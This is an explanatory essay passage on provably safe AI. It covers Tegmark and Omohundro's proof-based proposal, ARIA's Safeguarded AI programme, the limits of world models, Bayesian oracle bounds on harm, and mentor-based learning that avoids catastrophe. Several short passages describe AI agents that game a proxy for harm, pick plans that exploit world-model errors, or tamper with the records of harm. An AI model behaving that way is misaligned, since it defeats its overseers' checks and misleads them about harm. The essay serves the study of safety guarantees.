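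### "The only path"

A year earlier, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had made the stronger claim in *Provably safe systems* that only proofs can guarantee safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human experts at practically any task. In their view, engineers can model physical, digital and even social systems precisely enough to define what an AI may do. An AI that nobody understands would then have to supply a safety proof with each action it recommends, much as Bob's model has to prove each answer in algebra. Chips and sensors would also come with physical proofs that they meet their specifications, and would erase their secret keys if anyone tampered with them.

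In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a small demonstration. A program examined a neural network that had learned to add, and wrote Python code for the algorithm it found. The researchers then proved in the verification language Dafny that the code adds all numbers correctly. Addition has an exact specification and needs no world model, so the demonstration leaves the two harder components untested. Tegmark also proposed outlawing AGI that has no quantitative safety bounds, just as the law forbids selling drugs without them.

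### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed and first directed. The original plan, from early 2024, was for advanced AI to do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In April 2025, nine British teams were due to work on guarantees for applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

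In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the plan that would have developed specialised AI systems. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. His leading idea for a demonstration was now a formally verified firewall, which could protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

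ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for the cancelled part to tools that help large numbers of AI agents write formal models and proofs. *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan that Dalrymple's successor, Ammann, published in May 2026, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA also dropped a second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, where it is funding eight projects with £22 million. Their aims include containing AI agents and protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The programme ends in late 2027.

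In early December 2026, ARIA's web page for its *Safeguarded AI* programme gave no measured results from a working demonstration. It described a project on pharmaceutical supply chains. The project team had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply processes, and begun working with industrial partners.

The best practical evidence Ammann cites comes from HACMS, an older American military research programme. Its formally verified components, such as the operating-system core seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. However, people programmed seL4 by hand. For now, ARIA's programme mostly concerns guarantees for software that AI writes, which are easier to obtain than guarantees for what an AI agent does in the world.

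### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to show that the Perseverance Mars lander's software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but the proof didn't cover the landing itself. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%.

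The hardest case he discusses is a machine that makes DNA to order and provably never makes anything harmful. He argues that predicting exactly what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one unusually simple cell's life, and the human body has about 36 trillion cells. Someone would also have to measure the body's initial state in similar detail. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said such proposals require "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

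Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest something much easier, a machine that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. This requires a list of forbidden sequences and a proof that the machine rejects them, but no simulated bodies. Dickson's objection doesn't affect this guarantee, but the guarantee doesn't cover pathogens missing from the list, which are a main worry if AI can design new ones.

Proponents answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by saying that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. If ε is one in a million and the agent takes one step per second, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 92% for a day but only 7% for a month. Someone also has to establish ε by other means, because a proof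 inside the model can't.

A model doesn't have to predict people's behaviour if it covers everything they might do. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does this for the driver in front, within assumed limits on braking. The more behaviour a model covers, the more cautiously the car must drive. If the model puts no limits on what other drivers might do, a car may be provably safe only if it stays off the road.

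Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must have an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. This doesn't seem right to me, or at least it isn't enough for their proposal. Someone planning a burglary needs only one way into the house, but someone proving the house secure has to consider all of them. They are more convincing when they say that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, though they can still be false.

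Even a correct proof helps only if it describes the machine being used. Dickson points out that a buyer can't easily tell whether a machine's circuits match the ones in the proof, and someone using a chatbot over the internet can't check at all. Tegmark and Omohundro's tamper-proof hardware is meant to solve this, but Ammann still lists it among the open problems.

### Defining harm

It is hard to define harmful advice precisely enough to guarantee that a chatbot never gives it. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and how, and people disagree about borderline cases. Engineers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs from its weights. Misinformation is no easier to define, as Dickson notes, because a genuine photograph can mislead people when it appears out of context.

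A measurable substitute for harm may work well until a capable system starts to optimise for it. The system then tends to find cases where the substitute indicates little harm but people get hurt anyway. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this, but reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do.

They also recommend specifying the whole system instead of its parts. For a self-driving car, a collision is easy to define, whereas nobody can define correct recognition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels. This approach works well for cars, but an AI office assistant that writes letters and negotiates with suppliers has no such simple definition of failure.

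### World models that come from data

Dalrymple and colleagues expect that engineers will need machine learning to build world models of people, economies and ecosystems. The guarantee is then subject to the problem it was supposed to solve, because a learned model can be wrong about situations that its data don't cover, as in Young's example of the hidden bit.

An agent can make errors in the world model more harmful by searching over plans. If it proposes thousands of plans and keeps those that pass the verifier, it will tend to select plans that are safe in the model but unsafe in reality, even if the proof about each plan is flawless.

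In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues admitted that proving even simple properties of software took a lot of specialised labour. This is a much smaller problem now that language models write millions of lines of such proofs. Easier proving also makes it practical to use larger and more cautious world models, and to test a specification by checking that it rules out known failures. But the proofs don't show that a sensor works or that the list of dangers is complete. Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proving, and doubted only that it would soon help enough with modelling and specification.

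With today's methods, engineers could guarantee that an agent can't log in to a system without the right credentials, provided the hardware works as modelled. A guarantee that the agent will never harm anyone in an open environment would apply only to their model of that environment.

### Trusting the most worrying plausible theory

If nobody knows which world model is right, a system can consider many at once, as Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). They assume that one of the models is right. Averaging the models' estimates of the risk could be disastrous if most of them underestimate it. The highest estimate is always safe to use, because it is at least as high as the right model's. But some model will predict disaster for almost any action, so the system has to discard models that the data make implausible without discarding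 the right one.

The system gives each theory a prior probability and updates it by Bayes' rule as observations arrive. There may be infinitely many theories, as long as they can be numbered. The first theorem applies when the observations are i.i.d., no two theories predict the same distribution, and the true theory has a prior above zero. With enough data, the true theory then becomes and remains the most probable.

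Now take the theory with the highest value of

(probability of the theory) × (harm it predicts for this action).

The chosen theory can't be more probable than the true theory, so it must predict at least as much harm, and its prediction is an upper bound on the real risk. The theorem doesn't specify how many observations are needed before this holds, so a user can't tell whether the guarantee applies yet.

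An agent's actions affect what it observes, so its data aren't i.i.d. The second theorem drops this assumption. The system ranks the theories by probability and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it. If

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate among the remaining theories is an upper bound on the real risk, for every action and at all times. The proof uses the fact that data from the true theory seldom count heavily against it. The chance that its probability ever drops below δ times its prior is at most δ, and above that level the system always keeps it.

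For example, suppose four theories each have a prior of 25%. After some observations, their probabilities are 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and their estimates of an action's risk are 0.1%, 0.5%, 20% and 90%. For 95% confidence, α must be below 1.25%. At α = 1.2%, the system discards only the last theory and bounds the risk at 20%, while the weighted average of all four estimates is 2.9%. For 99% confidence, α must be below 0.25%, so the system keeps the last theory and the bound rises to 90%.

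Bengio and colleagues tried this on a simulated game with ten levers. Ten hidden bits determined the average payouts, which gave 1,024 theories. A payout above a threshold blew up the machine. With a small α, the agent refused almost every lever, so it rarely died and earned little. With α close to 1, it died often. At values in between, it did about as well as an agent that averaged the theories. To get 95% confidence from the theorem, α would have to be below about 0.005%.

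In a real environment, the true theory's prior would be far smaller than one in 1,024, so the system would have to keep many more theories and would probably refuse far more actions. If the true theory isn't on the list at all, neither theorem applies. With i.i.d. data, the system then settles on the theories that fit best on average, which can still be wrong about a rare disaster.

Learning about harm poses another problem, because one theory may predict when harm occurs and another when somebody *records* harm. The two make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate, but if an agent tampers with the records, the data will favour the second theory. With a small enough α, the system very probably keeps both theories until the records first fail, so it could treat tampering as harmful and avoid it from the start.

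Exact Bayesian updating over rich theories takes far too much computation, so Bengio and colleagues expect to approximate it with neural networks. They don't yet know how to make sure that the agent hasn't learned to exploit errors in the network that estimates the risk.

So an agent in an open environment could have a conditional guarantee. If one of its theories is true and its calculations are accurate, then with 95% confidence, none of its actions exceeds the permitted risk. The risks from individual actions still add up over a run.

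### A mentor for mistakes that can't be undone

Most learning algorithms improve by trial and error, which doesn't work when a single serious mistake can be irrecoverable. In 2020, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter combined Bayesian reasoning with a mentor whom the agent can ask for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) also uses a mentor, but without the Bayesian reasoning.

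Their agent faces T situations in a row. In each one, it either acts by itself or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. It never finds out how risky an action was. Its regret is the mentor's chance of getting through all T situations without a catastrophe, minus the agent's chance.

The first theorem shows that if an agent's share of questions approaches zero as T grows, then for large T there is some environment in which the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections and chooses the safe action in each section independently. In a section where it has never asked, the agent can only guess. Each wrong guess is only slightly dangerous, but over a long run there are enough of them to make a catastrophe nearly certain.

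The second theorem adds two assumptions:

- The agent knows a class of rules that contains the mentor's, and this class is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. For some classes, the situations must also be spread out enough that no tiny group of them comes up too often.
- What is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If the agent copies the mentor's action from a situation at distance r, this adds at most L × r to the risk, for some fixed number L.

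The agent gives each rule a weight and lowers the weights of rules that disagree with the mentor. It occasionally asks the mentor at random, and it always asks before taking an action that the mentor hasn't taken in a similar enough situation. Learning keeps mistakes rare, and asking about unfamiliar situations keeps each mistake small. As T grows, the agent's regret and the share of steps on which it asks both approach zero. The regret result is stronger than a low average error rate because regret here concerns the total chance of a catastrophe over the whole run.

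It can take a very long time, however. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the share of steps on which the agent asks a question shrinks like T^(−1/(4n+2)) over T steps, leaving out constants and logarithms. For n = 1, that is 10% over a million steps. For n = 10, it is still 72%, and reaching 1% would take about 10⁸⁴ steps. These are upper bounds, so a real agent might ask much less.

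*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also perform a task and whose actions permanently change what happens next. An agent without help cannot reliably succeed in this setting, because if one of two untried actions leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, it cannot tell which is which.

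Some earlier guarantees, including those in Cohen and Hutter's line of work, avoided the problem because they measured an agent's performance only from the state it had reached. An agent that had ruined everything could count as a success because none of its remaining options was better. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and acts independently. They prove that the agent's average shortfall in reward and how often it asks questions can both approach zero, even with infinitely many possible situations and no chance to start again.

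The assumption about similar situations is the weak point for many agents. Changing one character in a command can turn a harmless clean-up into the deletion of a company's database. The agent needs a measure of distance that puts those two commands far apart, and nobody knows how to build one that works for every situation an agent might face.

If the assumptions hold, such an agent should become nearly as safe as its mentor over a long enough run, while asking for help less and less often. This might work very well for a surgical robot with an experienced surgeon as its mentor. The guarantee is of little use if the mentor also makes fatal mistakes, and some tasks may be so hard that no person can judge what is safe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use the agent at all if no safe mentor exists.
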